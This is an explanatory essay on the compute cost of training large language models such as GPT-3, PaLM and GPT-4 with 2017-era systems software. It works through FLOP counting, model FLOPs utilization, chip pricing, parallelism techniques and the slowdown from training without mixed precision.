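# What frontier AI models would have cost to train with 2017 software

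## What a training run costs and how the figure is calculated

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Each step is only multiplication and addition, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, either graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia sells, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs and runs itself.

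The price of such a run depends on the chips, the design of the model, and systems engineering, which makes given mathematics run faster, or run at all, on given hardware. Engineers learned to do most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, avoid moving data needlessly in and out of a chip's memory, split one model over many chips, and keep thousands of chips busy together. Most of these techniques were missing or immature in 2017. The question is what OpenAI and Google would have paid to train GPT-3, PaLM (Google, 2022) and GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) on the same chips with 2017 software. If systems engineering cut costs tenfold, explaining AI progress only by better chips and better ideas omits a large cause and probably overstates the effect of one of the other two. The omission matters little if the factor is nearer 1.5.

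### The formula

The compute cost of a training run is:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak throughput × MFU) × price per chip-hour

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. Peak throughput is the most FLOP/s a chip can do in a given number format, according to its specification. MFU (model FLOPs utilization) is the fraction of that peak that the run uses for calculations the model requires. The division gives the chip time the run needs in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to chip-hours. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for a library that trains language models, has the same expression for training time, with the number of chips added to the denominator. The number of chips doesn't affect the cost if MFU stays the same, so a thousand chips for a hundred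 days cost as much as ten thousand for ten.

Older software would not change two of the four terms, the FLOP the model needs and the rental price of the chips. It would lower peak throughput if it could not use a chip's fastest number format, and it would lower MFU if the chip spent more of its time idle or repeating work. Halving either one doubles the chip-hours. A technique's slowdown factor is how many times more chip-hours a run needs without it.

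### Counting the operations

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this in two steps. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, because it has to compute how both the weights and the inputs of every layer affect the error (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*).

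The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same stretch of text. The computation this step needs grows with the length of that stretch (the context) and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues considered it negligible when the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, is much more than a twelfth of the context length. GPT-3's width is 12,288, about 70 times a twelfth of its 2,048-token context. The more exact count in Korthikanti and colleagues would add less than 3% for a model of these dimensions, and GPT-3 itself needs less because half its layers use a partial form of attention that takes less computation. The rule fails at long contexts. Attention accounts for around 10% of all FLOP with 8,000 tokens of context and perhaps 90% with 128,000, according to MaxText. Developers still use the rule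 where it is suitable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, counts only those parameters, and estimates the omitted attention at about 2%.

D is the number of tokens that pass through the model during training, which can differ considerably from the size of the dataset. OpenAI assembled 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 but trained it on 300 billion, repeating Wikipedia more than three times and using less than half of the web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, therefore multiplies 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14×10^23 FLOP.

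### Peak throughput and utilization

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and the circuits used. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, for which Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, lists 14 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 28 with 16-bit numbers, and 112 with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices quickly. Versions of the chip differ, and Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, use 125 for the tensor-core peak. A utilization figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak it refers to. For example, a run at 25 TFLOP/s per chip uses 20% of a peak of 125 but almost 90% of a peak of 28.

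A run's MFU is the number of tokens it processes per second, multiplied by the FLOP each token requires and divided by the chips' combined peak FLOP per second. No real run reaches 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that calculating MFU requires only the model's design and its observed speed, with no readings from the hardware. MaxText expresses MFU as a ratio of times, so a run at 25% takes four times as long as it would on chips that always ran at their peak.

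Some publications report hardware FLOPs utilization instead, which also counts arithmetic that the chip repeats. Chips repeat arithmetic mainly because they are short of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and for a large model these may not fit on the chip. The usual remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, so the chip does 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 that the mathematics requires. Korthikanti and colleagues saw running times rise by 30–40%.

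Their tests on a model of GPT-3's size show why the distinction matters for cost. One training step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation. With their method, which avoids most of the recomputation, it took 13.75 seconds, at an MFU of 51.4% and a hardware utilization of 52.8%. Those figures imply that the slower version had an MFU of about 39% and a hardware utilization of about 52%. The two versions therefore have almost the same hardware utilization, although the slower one costs about a third more to run. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* prefers MFU for this reason, and multiplies other groups' figures by 0.75 (6 divided by 8) where they include a full recomputation.

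According to MaxText, programs differ in how they count attention computation, so two MFU figures may not be comparable. MFU also depends on the period it is averaged over. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining and 18% when the average includes the slow minutes after restarts. The bill for chip-hours covers those minutes too, so the cost formula needs the average that includes them.

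### GPT-3 worked through

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, published Li's estimate in 2020. Li divided 3.14×10^23 FLOP by 28 TFLOP/s to get 355 years of work for one V100. At $1.50 an hour, that comes to $4.6 million.

The 28 TFLOP/s figure is the V100's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, and Li applied no utilization factor to it. Li knew that tensor cores would in principle be four times faster, but expected far less than the full gain because 16-bit training had in practice sped up language models by at most a factor of four over 32-bit training. The estimate therefore assumes perfect utilization and uses the wrong peak, two errors that roughly cancel. Google, citing the PaLM paper, gives GPT-3 an MFU of 21%, and 21% of the tensor-core peak of 125 TFLOP/s is about 26 TFLOP/s.

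Patterson and colleagues also report a speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip, which they say OpenAI measured. That is 20% of the tensor-core peak and well above the 14 TFLOP/s that the V100 can reach with 32-bit numbers, so OpenAI cannot have done the bulk of the work in that format. The 26 and 24.6 figures may rest on the same data from OpenAI, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 chips and 14.8 days, but they do not include the number of chips among OpenAI's measurements. The number of chips hardly affects the cost, because the FLOP and the speed per chip fix the total at about 3.5 million chip-hours.

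An estimate that ignores utilization will be far too low. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on measuring the energy used in training, divides the same 3.14×10^23 FLOP by 130 TFLOP/s, the full peak of the fastest V100, to get about 28,000 GPU-days. That is less than a fifth of the real figure. Its method therefore also underestimates energy use, giving roughly 190 megawatt-hours compared with the 1,287 that Patterson and colleagues report.

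| Basis of the estimate | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tensor-core peak (*Carbontracker*) | 130 | 0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| 16-bit peak without tensor cores (Li) | 28 | 3.1 million | $4.7 million before Li's rounding |
| 21% MFU (Google) | 26 | 3.3 million | $5.0 million |
| Measured speed (Patterson and colleagues) | 24.6 | 3.5 million | $5.3 million |

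The measured speed is the best basis for GPT-3's actual cost, which makes the final run worth about $5.3 million at Li's price.

### Rental price, amortized cost and development cost

For the chip price, Li chose the lowest rate on offer, which is for customers who reserve a chip for three years. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the actual cost of training because they include the cloud company's margin.

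For a developer that owns its chips, the hardware cost of a training run is the value the chips lose during it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates this amortized cost from the number of chip-hours the run uses. It assumes that hardware loses value as fast as newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar, so that after a year it is worth about 72% of its purchase price. By this formula, a chip worth $20,000, with its share of the server and the network, costs about 74 cents an hour. Energy is added separately and is a small part of the total. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. Buying the cluster costs far more than either estimate. For GPT-4, the paper puts the amortized cost with energy at $40 million and the purchase of the hardware at $800 million.

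Epoch AI's 2023 study used a simpler version of the same idea, assuming a two-year life for every chip and an MFU of 35% for every run. Fixing the MFU is convenient for tracking growth over a decade, but GPT-3 ran at 20%, and the method cannot measure any savings engineers made by raising MFU.

Developing a model costs more than its final run because it also involves experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and salaries. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and staff, including their equity, at 29–49% of the total cost for the four models they examined. Their figure for GPT-3's hardware over its whole development is about $4 million, which is less than the rental bill for the final run alone, so comparing a hardware figure with a rental figure can be meaningless. Final runs are an even smaller share of a whole company's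 research compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The $5 billion includes basic research that isn't tied to any one model.

From here on, "cost" means only the compute cost of the final run. This excludes salaries, which do not rise in step with chip time, and experiments, because it is hard to guess which ones OpenAI or Google would have dropped had each cost several times more. The choice between rental and amortized prices matters less, because doubling the chip-hours doubles the hardware cost on either basis. The choice changes only the dollar amount that the slowdown factor multiplies. At Li's rate, a factor of four would raise the cost of GPT-3's final run from $5.3 million to about $21 million.

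## Choosing what to remove: the 2017 software baseline

A slowdown factor depends on what the imagined developer has to work with. "2017 software" could describe at least three situations, each with its own answer:

- a developer with the chips that OpenAI or Google really used and the software of 2017
- a developer with both the chips and the software of 2017
- a developer with the real chips who starts from the software of 2017 and then improves it, as engineers would

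The main case for all three models combines the real chips with the old software. This isolates systems engineering, since any extra cost must come from the software. But Google trained PaLM on its TPU v4, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, and no software from 2017 runs on either chip. The main case therefore assumes that somebody has ported the old software so that it runs correctly and multiplies matrices at a reasonable speed, and has done nothing else.

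Going back to 2017 chips as well would show what GPT-3 would have cost to train in 2017. But that figure would combine the effects of hardware and software, which are hard to separate. Feldman (2017), in *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*, reported that the V100 reached 15 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers (FP32), 50% more than its predecessor, the P100. With tensor cores it reached 120 TFLOP/s, which TOP500's *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild* puts at about five times what a P100 could do. So the V100 was 1.5 times as fast as a P100 for a developer with FP32 software, and about five times as fast for one whose software could use the tensor cores. The chip and the software produce that difference jointly, so any division of the credit is a convention. If we hold the chips fixed, we attribute to software everything gained by switching the tensor cores on, up to a factor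 of eight on a V100. Somebody studying hardware could reasonably count part of that gain as hardware progress.

The main case is also weak because a company that had bought thousands of V100s would not have left the tensor cores idle for three years. Its engineers would have looked for ways to use them and probably found some quickly. Allowing for this improvisation lowers the cost, so the case that includes it is the lower bound.

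The lower bound is not the main case because it requires guessing what the engineers would have invented. Improvisation is also systems engineering, so subtracting it leaves only the advantage of the techniques that developers eventually used over quick substitutes. This measures less than the value of the whole field. To limit the guessing, the lower bound allows only what a competent team could have built for itself in about a year from ideas already published.

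All three situations assume that the developer trains the same model, but a developer facing a much higher bill might have chosen a smaller model or a different design.

### What a good team had in the middle of 2017

The cutoff is mid-2017, when Google published the Transformer, the model design on which GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 are based. A well-staffed team would typically have worked in version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's library for building and training neural networks, and trained in 32-bit floating point (FP32). *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) still described FP32 as the format of modern training systems that October. Once trained, Google's translation system already did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers, but *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) specifies full precision for training.

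Data parallelism already worked well in 2017. Every chip holds a full copy of the model, processes a different part of the data, and then combines its gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) with those of the other chips. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, June 2017) reported training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with about 25 million parameters, in one hour on 256 P100s. The same job took 29 hours on eight, so 32 times as many chips gave about 90% of the ideal speedup. Much of this efficiency came from sending each layer's gradients over the network while the chips were still computing the next layer's. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, November 2017) reported doing it in 15 minutes on 1,024 P100s.

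Larger models made data parallelism harder because there were more gradients to send. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) trained a Transformer with 210 million parameters a little under ten times faster by using sixteen times as many GPUs. Data parallelism also doesn't help train a model too big for one chip, since every chip needs a complete copy.

For such models, engineers placed layers on different GPUs by hand. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes a translation model with four layers on four GPUs and its output stage on four more. Google's 2016 system used eight GPUs for sixteen layers, eight to read the sentence and eight to write the translation. Google trained twelve copies at once, so a basic English–French model used 96 K80 GPUs for about six days.

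Placing layers by hand restricted the design of the model. Google's layers were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Each layer could start as soon as the one below it had processed the first few tokens, so several GPUs could work at once. A layer that also read the sentence backwards would have made the layer above wait until the whole sentence had been read in both directions, so Google used only one such layer, at the bottom. Making every reading layer bidirectional would have left only two GPUs working in parallel.

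The method suits a Transformer less well because an ordinary Transformer layer processes all the tokens of a passage together, so the next GPU has no early results to start on. According to *Hybrid Data-Model Parallel Training for Sequence-to-Sequence Recurrent Neural Network Machine Translation* (2019), most frameworks still had no automatic model parallelism, and programmers had to write it themselves to suit the model and the GPUs.

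Google was already splitting very large models across many processors by 2012. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, Google's framework for training networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of CPU cores. (CPUs are general-purpose processors and do far less arithmetic per second than GPUs.) In 2017, teams still lacked a way to split a large Transformer across GPUs without leaving most of the GPUs idle.

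One apparent exception is a mixture-of-experts model from January 2017, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) used TensorFlow and 128 K40 GPUs to train this model, which had 137 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Each of its 131,072 experts had about a million parameters, so an expert fitted easily on one GPU and only its inputs and outputs had to travel between GPUs. Excluding the final word-prediction step, the forward pass took about 10 million multiplications per token, compared with about 175 billion for GPT-3.

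Even so, the GPUs averaged only 0.30 TFLOP/s, 7% of their peak. Shazeer and colleagues think this is because they did not enlarge the batch (the data processed between weight updates) in proportion to the number of GPUs. A version half the size, on 64 GPUs, reached 17%.

The model affects the baseline only in that a 2017 team could have saved memory in the same two ways as its developers. To fit up to a billion parameters on each GPU, they recomputed the experts' activations instead of storing them, and changed the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, to keep fewer values per parameter.

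### What came later

Most of the techniques to remove are easy to date:

| Technique | Developer | First published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | Baidu and Nvidia | October 2017 | Do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits |
| Mesh-TensorFlow | Google | November 2018 | Split individual matrices over many chips |
| GPipe | Google | November 2018 | Place groups of layers on different chips and keep them all busy |
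| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | Split each Transformer layer over several GPUs |
| ZeRO | Microsoft | October 2019 | Divide weights, gradients and optimizer values among chips instead of copying them |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and others | May 2022 | Compute attention in one GPU program |

PaLM and GPT-3 finished training before FlashAttention appeared, so removing it cannot raise their training costs. Only GPT-4 came late enough to have used it.

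Mixed precision is hard to classify because the V100 and the paper that explained how to train with 16-bit numbers both came out in 2017. The main case keeps the real chips, so only the paper's date matters there, but it matters a great deal. For the faster version of the V100, Nvidia specifies a peak of 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 TFLOP/s with tensor cores, and a developer without mixed precision is limited to the lower figure.

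A cutoff in the middle of the year excludes the paper, but a result that depended on a four-month difference would be fragile. The software, however, came later than the paper. Narang and colleagues had to modify Caffe, another training library, to use the tensor cores for most of their image-classification tests on the V100. They ran the speech-recognition tests on older GPUs, storing numbers in 16 bits to imitate the new chip.

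Nvidia's *TensorFlow Release 17.10*, a package based on TensorFlow 1.3, included the GPU libraries for the V100, so some users had them by the autumn. The standard version of TensorFlow gained built-in support for the same libraries in January 2018 (Moroney, 2018, *Announcing TensorFlow 1.5*). A day before that announcement, AWS (2018) called 1.5 the first version to exploit the V100's computing power and advised customers to test the pre-release before relying on it. Nvidia did not turn on tensor cores for 16-bit recurrent networks, including LSTMs, in its own package until *TensorFlow Release 18.04*.

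At the end of 2017, a team could have read how to do mixed-precision training, but would have had to write much of the code itself or depend on Nvidia's package. The main case therefore leaves out mixed precision.

The lower bound has to include some of it, because engineers soon found a shortcut. In May 2018, *Fast Neural Machine Translation Implementation* (2018) said that using 16-bit numbers efficiently would take "a comprehensive redevelopment of the GPU code". Its program instead used a routine that accepts 32-bit matrices, converts them to 16 bits, multiplies them on the tensor cores and returns a 32-bit result. The program only ran finished models, which is easier than training because there are no small gradients to lose in the rounding.

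Ott and colleagues at Facebook were training in 16 bits by June, eight months after the mixed-precision paper. On the same eight V100s, 16-bit arithmetic raised their Transformer's training speed from 54,000 tokens per second to 143,000. Combining the gradients less often and processing more text at a time raised it to 202,000, or 3.7 times the FP32 speed. They report a total speedup of 4.9 times. The additional gain comes from a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each update), which let the model reach the same quality with about a fifth fewer tokens. This gain counts as a better training method rather than systems engineering because it reduces the FLOP needed.

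### How well 2017 software used its chips

The original Transformer offers a test of the software available at the cutoff. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) estimates the training compute of its larger model at 2.3×10^19 FLOP by multiplying the training time, 3.5 days, by eight P100s and an assumed 9.5 TFLOP/s for each. This figure measures GPU time rather than operations performed, so it would have been the same if the chips had been idle half the time.

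The 6ND rule gives the operations that the model required. It had 213 million parameters, and each training step took 1.0 second and covered about 25,000 tokens of the source language and 25,000 of the target language. One half of the model, the encoder, reads the source text, and the other half, the decoder, produces the translation, so each parameter handles about 25,000 tokens per step and not 50,000. The calculation is then:

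6 × 213 million × 25,000 ≈ 3.2×10^13 FLOP per step

Each of the eight GPUs therefore averaged 4.0 TFLOP/s, which is 42% of the 9.5 TFLOP/s that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, or 38% of the 10.6 TFLOP/s that Nvidia specifies for the fastest P100. Because the batch size and step time are rounded, the utilization can't be stated more precisely than "roughly 40%". The whole run needed about 9.6×10^18 FLOP, well under half the published figure. Using all 50,000 tokens by mistake would give a utilization of over 80%, which is hard to believe for a real training run.

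The same method works for other models of the period:

| Model and chip | TFLOP/s per GPU | Peak assumed | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues' models without large mixtures of experts, K40, FP32 | 1.07–1.29 | 4.29 | 25–30% |
| Smaller Transformer (65 million parameters), P100, FP32 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Larger Transformer, P100, FP32 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 42% |
| Ott and colleagues, V100, FP32 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 54% |
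| Ott and colleagues, V100, 16-bit | 22.5 | 125 | 18% |

Old software could evidently keep a GPU fairly busy. Transformers helped because most of their work is large matrix multiplication, and programmers had already written very fast code for that. Vaswani and colleagues chose their form of attention partly because it could use that code. The 54% is slightly generous for 2017, since Ott and colleagues wrote their program a year later in PyTorch, a newer library. Their FP32 version ran 2.2 times as fast as the original, but its chip had only about 1.5 times the peak speed, so some of the difference may be due to better programming.

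A slowdown factor must compare speeds in FLOP/s, because software with higher utilization can still be slower. The FP32 percentages in the table are all higher than GPT-3's 20%, but FP32 training on a V100 ran at 8.5 TFLOP/s, about a third of the 24.6 TFLOP/s that OpenAI measured for GPT-3. When Ott and colleagues switched to 16-bit numbers, their utilization fell from 54% to 18% while their speed rose 2.6 times. The tensor cores raised the V100's peak eightfold but left its memory bandwidth at 900 gigabytes per second, so it became much harder to supply numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

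The Transformers in the table were also small enough for each GPU to hold a full copy, so the 40% describes how fast 2017 software ran when it did not have to split the model. The larger model's weights take up less than a gigabyte in FP32. GPT-3's take up 700 gigabytes, and a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so the 40% cannot simply carry over to GPT-3.

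## Training without mixed precision

A team with 2017 software would train even a model small enough for one chip more slowly, because it would do all its arithmetic in 32-bit floating point (FP32). Mixed precision does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer and keeps 32 bits for the few quantities that need them. This lets the chip use its tensor cores. A 16-bit value also takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, so the chip can move twice as many values per second.

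### How the method works

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. Some of its bits hold an exponent, which sets the range of values the format can represent, and others hold the digits, which set the precision. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 digit bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. The largest value FP16 can represent is 65,504, and the smallest positive value is 2^-24, about 6×10^-8.

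A training step under the method of Narang and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The program keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounds it to FP16 for use in this step.
2. In the forward pass, it multiplies FP16 weights by FP16 activations. It adds up the products in FP32, because each sum can have thousands of terms and rounding errors would build up, and then rounds the result to FP16 for storage.
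3. It multiplies the loss, the number that measures the model's error, by a constant such as 1,024.
4. The backward pass computes the gradients in FP16. Every gradient is proportional to the loss, so each comes out 1,024 times too large.
5. The program converts the gradients of the weights to FP32, divides them by 1,024 and uses them to update the master copy.

Mixed precision keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights because each update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. Near 1, neighboring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. A thousand such updates should move the weight to 1.1 but would leave it at 1. When Narang and colleagues updated FP16 weights directly in a Mandarin speech-recognition model, accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms. With the master copy, accuracy matched that of FP32 training.

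Loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant, protects small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. For example, a gradient of 1×10^-8 rounds to zero because the nearest values FP16 can represent are zero and 6×10^-8. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 raises the gradient to about 1.02×10^-5, which FP16 can store with an error of about 0.1%. Dividing the gradient by 1,024 in FP32 then gives almost exactly 1×10^-8 again.

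Some models need loss scaling more than others. The image classifiers that Narang and colleagues tested trained well without it. An object detector failed to train without it, but a scaling factor of 8 was enough to match its FP32 accuracy. A language model called bigLSTM needed a factor of 128, and without scaling it trained normally for 300,000 steps before going wrong. A team developing 16-bit training on its own could therefore have used a lot of chip time before noticing a problem.

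Too large a loss-scaling factor pushes gradients past FP16's maximum of 65,504, which ruins the update. Narang and colleagues left automatic adjustment of the factor to future work. Current software does this by raising the factor after a run of steps without overflow and cutting it as soon as an overflow occurs. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), switching this on takes one configuration change or a few lines of code.

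"Mixed Precision Training" found that mixed precision roughly halved total memory use, because activations took up most of the memory. The saving is smaller for a very large language model, which usually trains with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages per parameter. In mixed precision, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the FP32 master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's averages. In FP32, it needs 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the averages, so the total is 16 bytes either way. Training GPT-3 in FP32 would therefore double the memory needed for activations but leave the rest unchanged.

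BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits. Its range is about the same as FP32's, reaching down to around 10^-38, so it can easily represent a gradient of 10^-8. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) concluded that this makes loss scaling unnecessary and existing training programs easier to convert. However, BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16. Near 1, its numbers are about 0.008 apart, compared with 0.001 for FP16, so BF16 training still needs FP32 sums and usually a master copy. The V100 has no circuits for BF16, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-3 in FP16.

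### Peak speed in each format

Nvidia specifies these peaks, in TFLOP/s, for the fastest version of each chip:

| Chip | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | FP8 | 16-bit peak ÷ FP32 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | none | 125 (FP16 only) | none | 8.0 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | none | 16.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | 14.8 |

The figures are for dense matrices. Nvidia also advertises peaks twice as high for the A100 and H100 when half the numbers in a matrix are zero, but ordinary training can't use that speedup. TF32, a 19-bit format with FP32's range and FP16's precision, lets tensor cores work on values that the program stores in FP32.

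Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates from limited data that peak speed is roughly ten times higher in tensor-core FP16 than in FP32. When each chip is compared with its own FP32 speed, the average gain is about 8 times, and the H100's is about 15 times. The gain comes partly from using numbers with fewer bits and partly from Nvidia devoting more of each chip to the formats that AI developers use.

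The ratio of peak 16-bit throughput to peak FP32 throughput doubled between the V100 and the A100 and has changed little since. The H100 has a higher ratio than the A100 only when it uses FP8 instead of 16-bit formats, which raises the ratio to about 30.

### From the ratio of peaks to a slowdown

Nobody who went back to FP32 on an A100 would see training slow by a factor of 16. The slowdown depends on the speeds that runs really reach:

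slowdown = achieved low-precision FLOP/s ÷ achievable FP32 FLOP/s

FP32 has a lower peak speed than mixed precision, but FP32 runs use a larger share of their peak, as Ott and colleagues' tests showed. Suppose a training step on a V100 takes 100 milliseconds in FP32, with 80 spent on matrix multiplication at full speed and 20 on simpler operations limited by memory speed. With mixed precision, tensor cores cut the 80 to 10, and halving the bytes cuts the 20 to 10. The step then takes 20 milliseconds, so it is five times as fast, even though matrix multiplication is eight times as fast. Utilization falls from 80% to 50% because matrix multiplication takes up only half of the shorter step.

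The simpler operations matter more on newer chips because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. A V100 can do about 17 operations in FP32, or 140 on its tensor cores, in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An H100, whose bandwidth Epoch AI lists as 3.3 terabytes per second, can do about 20 in FP32 or 300 on its tensor cores.

The next table applies the formula with FP32 utilizations of 55% and 80%. The first is close to the 54% that Ott and colleagues reached on V100s, and the second would take excellent code and very large matrices. For low precision, one row uses GPT-3's measured speed and most of the others assume 40% utilization, which is well inside the 20–70% range that Epoch AI gives for training. The FP8 row assumes that FP8 makes the whole run only a quarter faster than BF16, because parts of a model have to stay in higher precision.

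| Chip and format | Low-precision utilization | TFLOP/s | Slowdown if FP32 reaches 55% | Slowdown if FP32 reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, FP16, at GPT-3's speed | 20% | 24.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| V100, FP16 | 40% | 50 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| A100, BF16 | 40% | 125 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| H100, BF16 | 40% | 396 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| H100, FP8 | 25% | 495 | 13.4 | 9.2 |

At equal utilization, going back to FP32 multiplies the cost of training by a factor twice as large on an A100 as on a V100. GPT-3's factor is low because OpenAI got only a fifth of the tensor cores' peak throughput, so switching to FP32 would have slowed training less.

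A breakdown of GPT-3's running time gives a similar estimate. At the tensor cores' full speed, the required arithmetic would have taken 20% of the time. The other 80% was spent on memory traffic, communication between chips, waiting, and multiplication that ran below peak speed. In FP32, the arithmetic would take eight times as long, or 160% of the original time. The total would be 240% if the other 80% stayed the same, and 320% if it doubled along with the number of bytes. A factor of about 3 therefore looks reasonable for GPT-3, and it is close to the 2.6 that Ott and colleagues measured when they changed only the number format.

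### Measured gains

*Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats by training ViT-B/16, a Transformer that classifies images, on a single RTX A6000, a workstation GPU of the A100's generation. Compared with FP32, TF32 raised efficiency by 63%, and PyTorch's automatic mixed precision, which chooses a format for each operation, raised it by 188%. Using the memory that mixed precision freed to double the batch size increased the gain to 195%.

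Efficiency here means images processed per joule of electricity used by the whole server. Speed rose more than efficiency because the server's CPUs drew more power as they prepared images for a faster GPU, so mixed precision made training at least 2.9 times as fast. This card's 16-bit peak is only about four times its FP32 peak, so the run achieved at least 70% of the theoretical gain. On V100s, Ott and colleagues' first switch to 16 bits achieved about a third of a theoretical eightfold gain. Peak speed is harder to reach when it is higher relative to memory speed, which is a reason to distrust the higher factors in the table above until someone measures them on a large model.

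The study measured only how fast the GPU processed images, but mixed precision could also change how many images a model needs for training. The accuracy results of Narang and colleagues make a large effect unlikely. In their tests, for instance, ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of images correctly when trained with mixed precision and 75.9% when trained in FP32.

In their 2017 paper on mixed precision, Narang and colleagues reported speedups of 2 to 6 times for individual operations on the V100's architecture and left the timing of complete training runs to later work. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) incorrectly credits them with showing that mixed precision makes training two to three times as fast.

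López-Rauhut and colleagues found that mixed precision roughly halved training speed on GPUs without tensor cores, because those chips handle FP16 more slowly than FP32.

### Shortcuts on GPUs

A team porting FP32 software to an A100 could avoid most of the slowdown by turning on TF32. PyTorch used TF32 by default until version 1.12, when its developers turned it off by default to favor numerical accuracy. TF32's peak throughput is half of BF16's, and 32-bit storage doubles the memory traffic, so a training step should take at most about twice as long as in mixed precision.

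On a V100, a routine that converts 32-bit matrices to 16 bits just before multiplying them has the same limit, although training this way might also need loss scaling. Neither shortcut was available in mid-2017, so only the lower bound includes them. For GPT-3, the factor is about 3 in the main case and somewhat under 2 in the lower bound. For a model trained on A100s at 40% utilization, the main-case factor could be four or more times the lower-bound factor.

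### TPUs

Google's TPUs have no circuit that multiplies FP32 matrices directly. By default, they multiply in BF16 and add up the products in FP32, according to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*. A program that needs more precision has to build each product from several BF16 multiplications.

Ho (2025), in *Control MXU Floating Point Precision*, illustrates this with decimal numbers. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers and we want 9.111 × 9.222, which is 84.02 to four digits. Rounding first gives 9.1 × 9.2 = 83.72. We can instead split each number in two and multiply the parts:

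(9.1 + 0.011) × (9.2 + 0.022) ≈ 83.72 + 0.2002 + 0.1012 = 84.0214

This takes three multiplications, because the fourth product, 0.011 × 0.022, is too small to change the rounded answer. FP32 has three times as many significant bits as BF16, so full precision requires splitting each number into three parts. That makes nine products, and dropping the three smallest leaves six. The result equals true FP32 except sometimes in the last bit.

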